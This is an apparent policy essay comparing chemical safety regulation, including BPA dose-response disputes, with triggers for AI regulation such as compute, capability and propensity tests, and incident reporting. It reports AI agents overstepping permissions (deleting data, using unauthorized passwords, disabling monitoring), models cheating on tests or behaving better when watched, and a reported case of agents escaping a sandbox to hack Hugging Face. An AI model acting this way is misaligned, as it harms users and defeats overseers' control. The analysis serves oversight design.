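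Legislators might also want to combine compute with the number of users. A model at 60% of a compute limit and 50% of a user limit would score 1.1, like the chemical site. However, risk is hazard multiplied by use, so adding the two fractions gives the wrong answer at the extremes. The sum would cover a harmless translation model as soon as it reached the user limit. The fractions in the Seveso sum are comparable because the limit quantity of each substance is meant to be about equally dangerous, but nobody knows how many users are equivalent to 10^26 FLOP.

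Another problem is that one file of model weights can become 10,000 copies in a day at almost no cost, so "the largest amount present at one time" has no useful meaning for an open-weight model. Six tonnes of chlorine, by contrast, can be in only one place, and a company that wants another six has to make or buy them.

### New uses of an old product

A chemical that is safe in a sealed industrial process may be dangerous in a household spray, even if the quantity stays the same. The Toxic Substances Control Act allows EPA to designate a use by rule as a "significant new use". The agency considers the expected volume and how the use would change people's exposure. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts that use, and since 2016 it has also had to wait for EPA to finish its review. In 2019, EPA issued such a rule for abandoned uses of asbestos, including vinyl floor tiles,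 so that companies could not resume them without a review.

EPA has to write the rule before companies begin a use, because a use that is already under way is not new.

This kind of trigger suits AI models well because changes that make a model more hazardous often need no further training. A customer may connect a chatbot to a bank account, or a developer may let a model work alone for days instead of minutes. A compute threshold doesn't cover either change, and the European rule for modified models depends on how much compute the modification takes. A regulator could list a few significant new uses, such as unsupervised control of a power grid, and require companies to give notice before deploying a covered model for any of them.

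The list would need frequent updates, since the uses of AI change much faster than those of most chemicals. It would also work mainly for hosted models, whose developers can see and restrict what customers do. A chemical manufacturer has some influence over its buyers because they need regular deliveries, but someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer. The release of an open model's weights is therefore the last new use that a regulator can reliably review in advance.

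## Chemicals whose effects do not rise steadily with dose

Safety limits for chemicals usually assume that a smaller dose is never more harmful than a larger one. Some chemicals that interfere with hormones appear to violate this assumption. Toxicologists call the pattern a non-monotonic dose response, meaning that the effect rises over one range of doses and falls over another. The pattern does occur, but it seems to be much rarer in disease than in early changes inside cells. The best-known candidate is bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use in plastics and can linings. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its limit for BPA by a factor of 20,000 in 2023, but because of a newly measured effect that rose with dose.

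### How standard tests set a limit

Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of a chemical, including one high enough to cause a clear effect. Among the lower doses, they look for the highest one at which the animals do no worse than untreated animals, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Regulators then divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, because people may be more sensitive than the animals and some people are more sensitive than others. *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) describes how EFSA did this for BPA in 2006. The NOAEL in rodents was 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, so EFSA set the limit at 0.05 milligrams, or 50 micrograms, per kilogram a day.

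This can fail badly if the effect peaks at a dose that nobody tested. The figures below are invented.

| Dose (mg per kg a day) | Tested? | Share of animals with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 5% |
| 0.005 | No | 10% |
| 0.05 | No | 30% |
| 0.5 | No | 12% |
| 5 | Yes | 5% |
| 50 | Yes | 20% |
| 500 | Yes | 60% |

The NOAEL is 5 milligrams, because the effect is no more common at that dose than in untreated animals. Dividing by 100 gives a safety limit of 0.05 milligrams, but the low-dose peak is at that dose, and the effect is six times as common there as in untreated animals.

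*The Case for BPA as an Obesogen* describes a study in which rats received BPA during pregnancy and nursing. Their offspring became fatter at 50 micrograms per kilogram a day, the same amount as EFSA's 2006 limit, but not at 250 or 1,250. If the researchers had tested only the two higher doses, they would have found no effect on weight. However, three doses are too few to establish the shape of the dose-response curve.

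An experiment on DEHP, a plastic softener, used more doses. According to *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity*, a high dose raised the activity of an estrogen-making enzyme in the brains of newborn male rats, and a dose 100 times lower seemed to do nothing. At a dose 37 times lower still, the activity fell. The usual safety factor would have been just large enough here, since it sets the limit 100 times below the apparent no-effect dose, and the dose that reduced the activity was only 37 times below it.

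### Why an effect can peak at a low dose

Hormones act by binding to receptors, which are molecules in or on cells. Some industrial chemicals bind to the same receptors. At dose D, the share of receptors that a chemical occupies is roughly D / (D + K), where K is the dose that fills half of them. Once most receptors are full, a higher dose adds little.

Saturation alone makes the effect level off. For it to fall again, something has to oppose it. Cells may respond to strong stimulation by removing receptors, or the chemical may also bind, less readily, to another receptor with the opposite effect. If the two effects are equally strong, the net effect is

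D / (D + K₁) − D / (D + K₂)

Suppose K₁ is 1 and K₂ is 100. As a share of the maximum effect the first receptor could produce alone, the net effect is then 9% at a dose of 0.1, 49% at 1, 82% at 10, 49% at 100 and 9% at 1,000. Each receptor's effect rises steadily with dose, but the difference between them peaks at a dose of 10. *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors* (Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2015) lists opposing effects of this kind as one of several possible mechanisms.

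In *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals*, Vandenberg and colleagues (2012) make the main case that regulators should worry about effects that do not rise steadily with dose. They gathered hundreds of examples from cell cultures, animals and studies of people, and called such effects "remarkably common" among hormones and the chemicals that disrupt them. They argue that high doses cannot predict the effects of low ones in these cases, so safety testing needs fundamental changes. The examples establish that the pattern exists in many settings, but they don't show what share of chemicals have it or how often it leads to disease.

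### How often such curves matter

EPA reached a much more reassuring conclusion in a draft review, *State of the Science Evaluation* (2013). Its scientists reviewed more than 2,000 documents in six months. They agreed that non-monotonic responses occur, but found them generally uncommon in living animals and rare in final outcomes, such as disease, after low or long-term exposure. They judged existing tests "highly unlikely to mischaracterize" a chemical that can disrupt hormones, because the tests are meant to find out whether a chemical is hazardous, not to describe everything it does.

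That is a reasonable defense of using high-dose tests to detect hazardous chemicals, but it is weaker as a defense of the limits that regulators calculate from those tests. In the invented example, the test correctly identifies the chemical as hazardous at 500 milligrams, yet the limit calculated from it is the most harmful low dose.

EPA asked the National Academies to review the draft. The National Research Council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's State-of-the-Science Evaluation* (2014) found that separate groups had written about the estrogen, androgen and thyroid systems without a common plan. Only the section on thyroid disruption in mammals properly explained its methods for finding and selecting studies. EPA's confidence in existing tests seemed to rest on expert opinion, and the committee could not determine whether the evidence supported it, though it did not say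 that EPA was wrong. EPA's website still labels the evaluation a draft.

EFSA examined the question in more detail in its *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses on EFSA's human health risk assessments* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021). The opinion started from 179 sets of animal data that earlier reviewers had put through six checks, including whether chance or a single odd dose group could explain a bend in the dose-response curve. Only ten sets passed all six, and another 36 passed five. These counts do not show how common such curves are among chemicals, because the reviewers had searched for studies that discussed them.

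Some of the most convincing cases were familiar drug effects. Caffeine, for instance, makes mice more active at moderate doses but not at very high ones.

More and colleagues explain that a bend at the high end of the dose-response curve does not affect the limit, because regulators base it on the lowest harmful doses. A bend at the low end matters if the effect is harmful or leads to harm. A small change in an enzyme, for example, may only be the body adjusting harmlessly. They also describe the case of tropane alkaloids, plant poisons that can contaminate food crops, which slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones. EFSA based its limit on the highest dose that did not slow the heart, which protects people from both effects. The ordinary method worked in this case because someone had measured the effect at low doses.

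### The dispute over CLARITY-BPA

US agencies tried to settle the argument over BPA with a joint research program called CLARITY-BPA. Government scientists ran a standard two-year rat study, the core study, and university laboratories examined animals and tissues from the program without knowing which dose each animal had received. The five doses ran from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day, each ten times the one before. Dosing began in the womb and either stopped at weaning or continued for life. Other rats received a synthetic estrogen to confirm that the study could detect estrogen-like effects.

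In February 2018, a draft report on the core study found that BPA "produced minimal effects", according to WGBH's *Plastic additive BPA not much of a threat, government study finds* (2018). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reaffirmed that BPA was safe at current levels in food packaging. The Endocrine Society, which represents hormone researchers, objected that the core study had not examined brain development, as Healio (2018) reported. The university results were not yet available.

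The final report listed statistically significant differences at low doses but gave them little weight because they did not grow with dose, sometimes appeared at only one low or middle dose, and were inconsistent between organs and time points. Rogers (2021) takes the opposite view in *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* At the lowest dose, the core study found more mammary cancers in females and more prostate inflammation in males. The university studies also found the largest number of effects at that dose. If BPA's effects peak at a low dose, researchers should expect to see effects at 2.5 micrograms that do not appear at 250.

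Chance can also produce this pattern. If a study measures 100 features that a chemical does not affect, and compares animals at each of five doses with untreated animals, a 5% significance test will flag about 25 of the 500 comparisons. Chance should spread these false positives evenly across the doses, so a reliable excess at the lowest dose would need another explanation. Rogers adds that a pilot study found BPA in the blood of untreated rats, which suggests contamination that could have hidden real effects.

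For BPA, EFSA required two neighboring doses to show an effect in the same direction, with at least one statistically significant. It also looked for biological plausibility or the same result in another study. These criteria guard well against chance findings, but with doses ten times apart they could miss a narrow peak. EFSA looked especially closely at one university group's curve for mammary-gland development. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* quotes EFSA's draft view that the pattern "may be a result of overfitting", or fitting a curve to random noise. More and colleagues found "no clear indications" of a non-monotonic response for BPA overall.

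In *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer (2025) argue that even the effects at the top dose were not truly harmful, and that the NOAEL is therefore 25,000 micrograms. One of the three works for Covestro, which makes BPA.

### Why EFSA cut the limit

EFSA had already lowered its limit for BPA to 4 micrograms per kilogram a day in 2015, mainly because of changes in the kidneys of mice. In 2023 it lowered the limit to 0.2 nanograms, or 0.0002 micrograms. The new limit came from a study of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. Pregnant mice drank water containing BPA, and researchers counted these cells in the spleens of their offspring.

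Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) give the results for female offspring in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*. Th17 cells made up about 1.2% of the cells counted in untreated mice, 2.1% at 4.75 micrograms per kilogram a day and 3.2% at 47.5. The effect rose with dose, so the cut in the limit did not depend on a non-monotonic curve. Earlier assessments had set the limit much higher because they relied on other effects, such as organ weight.

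EFSA estimated a cautious dose for a 40% increase in the cells, 0.53 micrograms (530 nanograms) in mice. It multiplied this by 0.0155 to allow for differences in how mice and people process BPA, and then divided by 50:

530 × 0.0155 / 50 ≈ 0.16 nanograms

which it rounded to 0.2. The factor of 50 combines 2.5 for remaining differences between species, 10 for differences among people and 2 because other effects might begin at even lower doses.

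Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected this basis and instead used reduced sperm counts in rats to propose a limit of 0.2 micrograms, a thousand times what EFSA allows. Leist and colleagues also reject the Th17 study. They argue that nobody knows whether more of these cells in a mouse's spleen leads to disease, that the raw data are unavailable and that no independent group has confirmed the result. EFSA had already addressed part of this criticism by pointing to links between Th17 cells and autoimmune disease and asthma. It also found effects on sperm, ovaries and uric acid at doses no more than about seven times higher.

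The European Medicines Agency also formally disagreed with EFSA. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) on Bisphenol A Regulation* defends the cut and notes that CLARITY-BPA did not measure Th17 cells. CLARITY-BPA therefore could not confirm or refute the cell count. Leist and colleagues argue that it found no evidence of the inflammation a change in Th17 cells might cause, but Rogers points to extra prostate inflammation at the lowest dose.

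In December 2024 the European Commission adopted Regulation 2024/3190, which bans BPA in most materials that touch food, including plastics and can coatings. The main transition period ended in July 2026. The case for a ban depends less on the exact limit than the scientific dispute might suggest, because adults' intake could exceed both EFSA's limit and BfR's. In data from 2008 to 2012, European adults took in about 0.1–0.4 micrograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day from food, which is 500–2,000 times EFSA's limit and up to twice BfR's. Intake has probably fallen since then.

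### Ways to regulate without a steady curve

Regulators could require tests at more doses, especially low ones, as both the National Research Council and EFSA's scientists recommend. This is expensive because going from three doses to seven, with one untreated group in either case, doubles the number of animals, and detecting small effects also requires larger groups. Tests on cells can cover many more doses, but the effects they find may not lead to disease.

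Regulators could also identify hazardous chemicals by how they act. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures* describes ten proposed "key characteristics" of hormone disruptors, such as acting on hormone receptors or altering how the body makes hormones. They could restrict a chemical with these characteristics without knowing the shape of its dose curve. But scientists may agree that a chemical changes something in the body and still disagree about whether the change is harmful, as in the Th17 dispute.

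Regulators can also restrict a whole class of chemicals. Many companies replaced BPA with the related bisphenols BPS and BPF. Rogers cites a review in which BPF was on average about as estrogenic as BPA, and BPS about a third as estrogenic. The EU's 2024 regulation therefore also restricts other bisphenols that have certain hazard classifications under EU law. A class rule prevents such substitutions, but a very broad one would also ban harmless related chemicals.

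### Where the comparison with model size breaks down

Standard toxicity tests and compute thresholds both focus on the high end of a scale, on the assumption that the untested low end is no worse. The mathematics of opposing effects can also apply to AI models. In the distractor-task explanation for the wrong answers of mid-size models, the abilities to do the distractor task and the intended task both rise with size, and only accuracy dips. A single cutoff can still work if it is set well below the low-dose peak, because it then protects people from the whole curve, much like the lower compute cutoff in the four-band example.

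But dose is an amount of exposure, whereas training compute is a property of the product. Ten micrograms and ten milligrams of BPA are the same chemical, while models trained with 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP are different products, often with different data and safety training. Comparing two such models is more like comparing BPA with a related chemical such as BPS than comparing two doses of BPA. The closest equivalent of dose in AI is how much a model is used. A regulator can reduce people's dose of BPA by limiting how much leaks out of packaging, but reducing a model's use does not change its training compute or its legal status under a compute threshold.

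Evidence from toxicology has limited relevance to AI. Researchers can give similar rats different doses and attribute differences in outcomes to the chemical, but commercial models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. The effects of related chemicals may peak at similar doses because the chemicals act on the same receptors. Those receptors don't change over decades, but a peak in risk among AI models could move or disappear when training methods change. Non-monotonic effects of hormone disruptors are therefore no evidence that mid-size models are especially dangerous.

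It is easier to test AI models at more sizes than to test chemicals at more doses. A developer that trains a family of models can run the same safety tests on every size, including those far below the legal threshold, without the extra animals or two-year wait that chemical studies can require. But the choice of tests matters as much as the range of sizes. EFSA's limit for BPA fell 20,000-fold because researchers measured a different effect. A regulator that tests models only for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons could similarly miss other hazards at every size.

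## Tests of capability and behavior as triggers

A law can base duties on what a model does in tests instead of on how much compute its training took. Many AI companies already choose their safeguards this way, and in 2026 the US government adopted a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models to review before release. Tests can identify a dangerous small model that a compute threshold exempts. But the results come late and depend on the testers' methods, and no affordable number of plain test runs can show that a model with millions of users is safe. Tests therefore work best as a second stage, after a cheaper rule has selected which models to test.

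### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability trigger applies if a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a virus. A propensity trigger applies if a model does something harmful without being asked, and does so more often than a set rate, for example if it deletes other people's files in more than 1% of its tasks. Testers measure capability by giving the model good tools, expert prompts and many attempts, because they want to see the most it can do. For propensity, they imitate ordinary use to see what the model normally does.

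In the hazard formula r × s, r is the chance of harmful behavior and s is the average harm. Propensity tests measure r, and capability tests indicate how large s could be. Capability matters most when a criminal supplies the intent. But an agent can also do damage that nobody asked for, and a capability test would miss a fairly weak model that does this often.

Propensity testing is much less developed than capability testing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives results from three biology capability tests but only one propensity test, for honesty. It also states that unsafe propensities "tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale". If so, neither compute nor an older model's results would predict them well.

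### Capability thresholds in company policies

Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine of the policies included capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). To set a threshold, a company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and describes the level of capability at which this becomes a serious risk. It then tests its models for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must protect the model's weights better against theft and make misuse harder before release. Most of the policies also commit the company to stop a release, or even development, if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place.

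OpenAI's policy has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

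Most of these thresholds are described in words, so someone at the company has to judge whether the test results amount to "meaningful" help. The policies of xAI and Magic, a coding company, rely more on numbers. xAI will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe when under pressure. This is a propensity threshold, but a lax one, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

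Lawmakers have built on these policies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may also include propensities. In both places, compute usually determines whether a model is covered, and its capabilities then affect which safeguards it needs. However, the developer sets the capability thresholds.

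### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for additional safety measures, including a pause. In principle, a limit on risk itself would be the best trigger, and other industries have such limits. In US aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company can release a model.

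Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits mainly to choose the capability thresholds. Suppose a government accepts a 0.1% chance each year that a model helps someone cause a catastrophe, and expects 1,000 serious attempts a year. Each attempt can then have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Experts would estimate how skilled a model has to be before its help raises the chance above that level, and set the capability threshold there. If there are actually 10,000 attempts a year, the permitted chance per attempt is ten times lower. The threshold can be no more reliable than these estimates, but the calculation makes them explicit. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so.

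### A propensity trigger in full

None of the laws with compute thresholds has a propensity trigger. The following design is hypothetical and covers agents that overstep their permissions.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model that a developer offers as an agent with access to files, accounts or code |
| What counts as a failure | Without being asked, the model deletes other people's data, uses a password it was not given, or turns off monitoring |
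| Scenarios | 300 realistic office and programming tasks, kept secret and regularly replaced |
| Tester | An independent laboratory that the regulator chooses and the developer pays |
| Number of runs | 10 per scenario, 3,000 in total |
| Rate and confidence | 1%, at 95% confidence |
| 20 failures or fewer | No further duties until the next major update |
| 21 to 39 failures | Another 3,000 runs with new scenarios |
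| 40 failures or more | Report to the regulator, keep logs of what the agents do, require human approval for deletions and payments, and retest after a fix |

A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would fail 30 times on average in 3,000 trials. It would have less than a 5% chance of failing 20 times or fewer, and less than a 5% chance of failing 40 times or more. The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1% if the model fails 20 times or fewer, and above 1% if it fails 40 times or more. Results between 21 and 39 are inconclusive. A law that put the burden of proof on the developer would impose the duties at 21 failures, while one that put it on the regulator would impose them at 40. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would usually avoid the duties under either law, since it has about a 92% chance of failing 20 times or fewer.

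These calculations treat every run as independent, which is optimistic. A model might fail in all ten runs of one scenario and in none of the others, and the 3,000 runs would then be worth little more than 300. This is why the design has many scenarios with a few runs each. Suppose a model always fails in 2% of situations and never in the rest. A test with 30 scenarios would miss the problem entirely with probability

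0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

however many times the testers repeated each one. With 300 scenarios, the probability falls to about 0.2%.

The 1% rate is arbitrary, and the right figure depends on how much harm a failure does and how often people use the model. If each failure costs $500, and the duties cost $2 million a year and prevent every failure, the duties are worthwhile for a model used a million times a year once its failure rate exceeds 0.4%. For a model used 100,000 times a year, the rate would have to exceed 4%. In Gray Swan's tests, only one model cheated in fewer than 1% of runs, so a 1% limit could cover nearly every current model if failure were defined as broadly as in those tests.

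### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a model goes through 300 independent runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

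| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but 300 clean runs cannot rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses. That many failures might be acceptable if they are wrong translations, but not if they are deleted medical records. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that heavy use can turn unlikely events into "eventual certainties". Even a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million uses.

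Researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare failures with fewer runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model at intervals as it writes and devotes more of the remaining runs to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. The method weights each partial answer so that the final estimate still applies to the model's ordinary behavior. It was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks. It relies on signals from inside the model, so an outside laboratory would need more access than an ordinary customer has.

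*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which estimates a rare failure rate by extrapolating from conditions in which failures are more common. In one check, the extrapolation started from batches of 512 to 1,000 runs. Measuring the rate directly at the far end of the extrapolation took 100,000 runs, which produced eight failures. Even that estimate is imprecise, because eight failures are consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 16 in 100,000. The extrapolation becomes less certain the further it goes, and its stated margins of error do not allow for a bend in the curve. Toxicologists face the same problem when they infer the effects of low doses from high ones.

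A regulator could use such methods to decide where to look more closely, but would find it hard to impose burdensome duties based on an extrapolation that the developer disputes. Errors in the extrapolation could also lead the regulator to miss a danger or waste effort on a false alarm.

### Tools, prompts and training to the test

The result of a capability test depends heavily on the testers' skill. Better prompts, extra training, more computation per answer and tools such as web search can all reveal abilities that a simple test misses. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A test can therefore prove that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

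A law can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum effort in testing. The EU's code of practice asks for techniques that are at least state of the art, and Anthropic's policy calls for testing models without the safety training that could hide an ability. Test results also need an expiry date. Microsoft's policy requires a new preliminary assessment at least every six months because tools and later training keep improving.

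Propensity results also depend on the test conditions. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) ran every model through the same scenarios under several conditions. A model's rate of overstepping on the same task could change greatly if its normal tool had permanently failed, or if the scenario implied a way to report problems. The paper recommends publishing each rate with the condition that produced it.

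The choice of test conditions can decide whether a law covers a model. Suppose a model fails in 0.2% of runs when its tools work and in 5% when one is broken. If a tenth of the scenarios include a broken tool, its overall failure rate is 0.68%, below the hypothetical 1% limit. If a fifth do, the rate is 1.16%, above the limit. The regulator should therefore fix the mix of scenarios before testing and base it on records of how people use agents.

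Developers may also train their models to pass the tests. This is most harmful in capability tests, since a developer could teach a model to give bad answers about viruses while it keeps the underlying knowledge, which a user might later recover with a little extra training. In propensity tests, such training is partly the aim. If a developer trains a model on thousands of situations in which it must not delete other people's files, and the model then leaves them alone in new situations as well, the rule has worked. But the model may instead learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Secret scenarios help detect this, especially if the laboratory compares the results with those from scenarios developers have already seen. Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested, so a regulator should treat a low failure rate as provisional and check it against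 records of real use.

### Results that come after training

A developer can budget compute in advance but cannot be certain how the finished model will behave, so it may spend $100 million on training before learning that extra duties apply to the model.

Developers already get some warning before a model is finished, however. OpenAI's policy provides for testing unfinished versions in some cases, and Microsoft's requires a quick assessment during pretraining, another when pretraining ends and a third before release. A law can also have tests trigger only duties that begin at release, just as carmakers get crash test results only after building the car. Duties that must start earlier, such as protecting a model against theft during training, still need a trigger that developers can apply in advance, and compute is better than tests for that purpose.

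The yearly review of SB 53's definitions must aim for triggers that are early, simple and verifiable from outside. A propensity test is much more complicated than a single number, since it involves 3,000 runs and a dispute over what counts as a failure. Its timing is less of a problem than it might seem, because the California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell if they are covered before they begin "to train or deploy" a model, and a test can give an answer before deployment. The law also requires earlier and simpler determinations only "if possible".

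Test results can be easier for outsiders to verify than training compute. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a published test, while outsiders can only roughly estimate the compute used to train it. But developers can train on published scenarios, so a reasonable compromise would be to keep the current scenarios secret and publish them once they are retired.

The department could recommend adding a test to the law's definitions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, advises lawmakers to plan for replacing a metric as well as changing its value.

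### The cost of testing small models

If each run costs $1, the hypothetical test costs $3,000 in model fees, which is trivial for a large developer. But testing the 80,000 or more modified Llama models on Hugging Face would cost at least $240 million. Most of their makers could not also pay for an outside laboratory.

Companies use simple comparisons to avoid needless capability tests. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that a model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires a full assessment only when a model is notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, or when six months of improvements in training and testing methods have accumulated. Magic has committed to running a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models score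 above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Rules like these would exempt nearly all modified versions of old models but would still catch a small model with unusual abilities if the benchmarks covered the right subjects.

G42's presumption works because a model that is worse at biology is less able to help make a biological weapon. It doesn't work for propensities, since a less capable model may well cheat more often. A regulator could limit propensity tests to models that companies sell as agents, which would leave out most hobbyists' models but also some that people download and turn into agents themselves. Testing could start with a short screen, which can be worthwhile even if it is imperfect.

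### Models that change after release

For an open-weight model, a propensity test result applies only to the version the laboratory tested. A user who trains the model to finish tasks whatever the consequences may raise its failure rate far above the legal limit without telling anyone.

Capability results stay valid longer if testers anticipate later changes to the model. OpenAI's policy suggests giving a model extra training during the tests if the company plans to release its weights, because users could do the same. A law could give testers a fixed budget, say $10,000, to make an open-weight model as dangerous as they can before its release, and apply the trigger to the modified model. This test would not account for better training methods or a user with a larger budget, but it would prevent a developer from passing only because of refusals that are easy to remove. Propensity triggers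 suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, since the developer controls every copy and can have a repaired version tested.

### The secret federal test

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, uses a capability test as a trigger. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also ask whether a model still under development will be covered, which partly solves the problem of late results.

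A government benchmark of this kind is a better way to choose models than the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's order, if the test is good. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it "a sturdier foundation for model review". The benchmark would cover a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the model were good enough at hacking. But it tests only for hacking, so it would miss a model that excelled at biology and was poor at hacking.

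Outsiders cannot judge whether the test is good because both the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, The Next Web reported. The rest of the framework is unclassified, but the White House has chosen not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at White House meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models, although one of them, GLM-5.3, has turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

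The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for documents about the framework, including its legal basis and which companies were taking part (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

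The government has also published less about its other tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May. In June, officials told the center to pause its public reports on these models, according to Gizmodo.

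The order rules out mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part in the framework. It also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so developers may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If that is right, companies in effect have a legal duty, and the public cannot read what triggers it.

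Some of the secrecy is justified. Published test questions would help developers train to the test, and detailed hacking tasks could help attackers. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model or the general criteria, and the Cato Institute (2026) argues that hiding these undermines the framework's credibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. They do not depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities, so they could check the test without making its questions public.

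## Incidents, user numbers and developer size as triggers

A law can also base duties on a serious incident, a large number of users or the size of the company that built a model. Each can cover models that a compute threshold misses. But incident reports come late, nobody can count the users of a downloaded model, and a small firm can build a dangerous model. California's reporting rule did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. The main reason seems to be the law's narrow definition of an incident, so a lower compute threshold would probably not have been enough to bring it under the rule.

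### What California requires developers to report

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
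4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, so they don't require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt yet.

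All four kinds of incident also depend on the compute threshold, because they concern frontier models. An incident adds a duty for developers the law already covers, but it never brings another developer under the law.

### The Hugging Face case

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safety filters turned off, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

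At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Most published explanations cite the law's definition of an incident. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing hacking.

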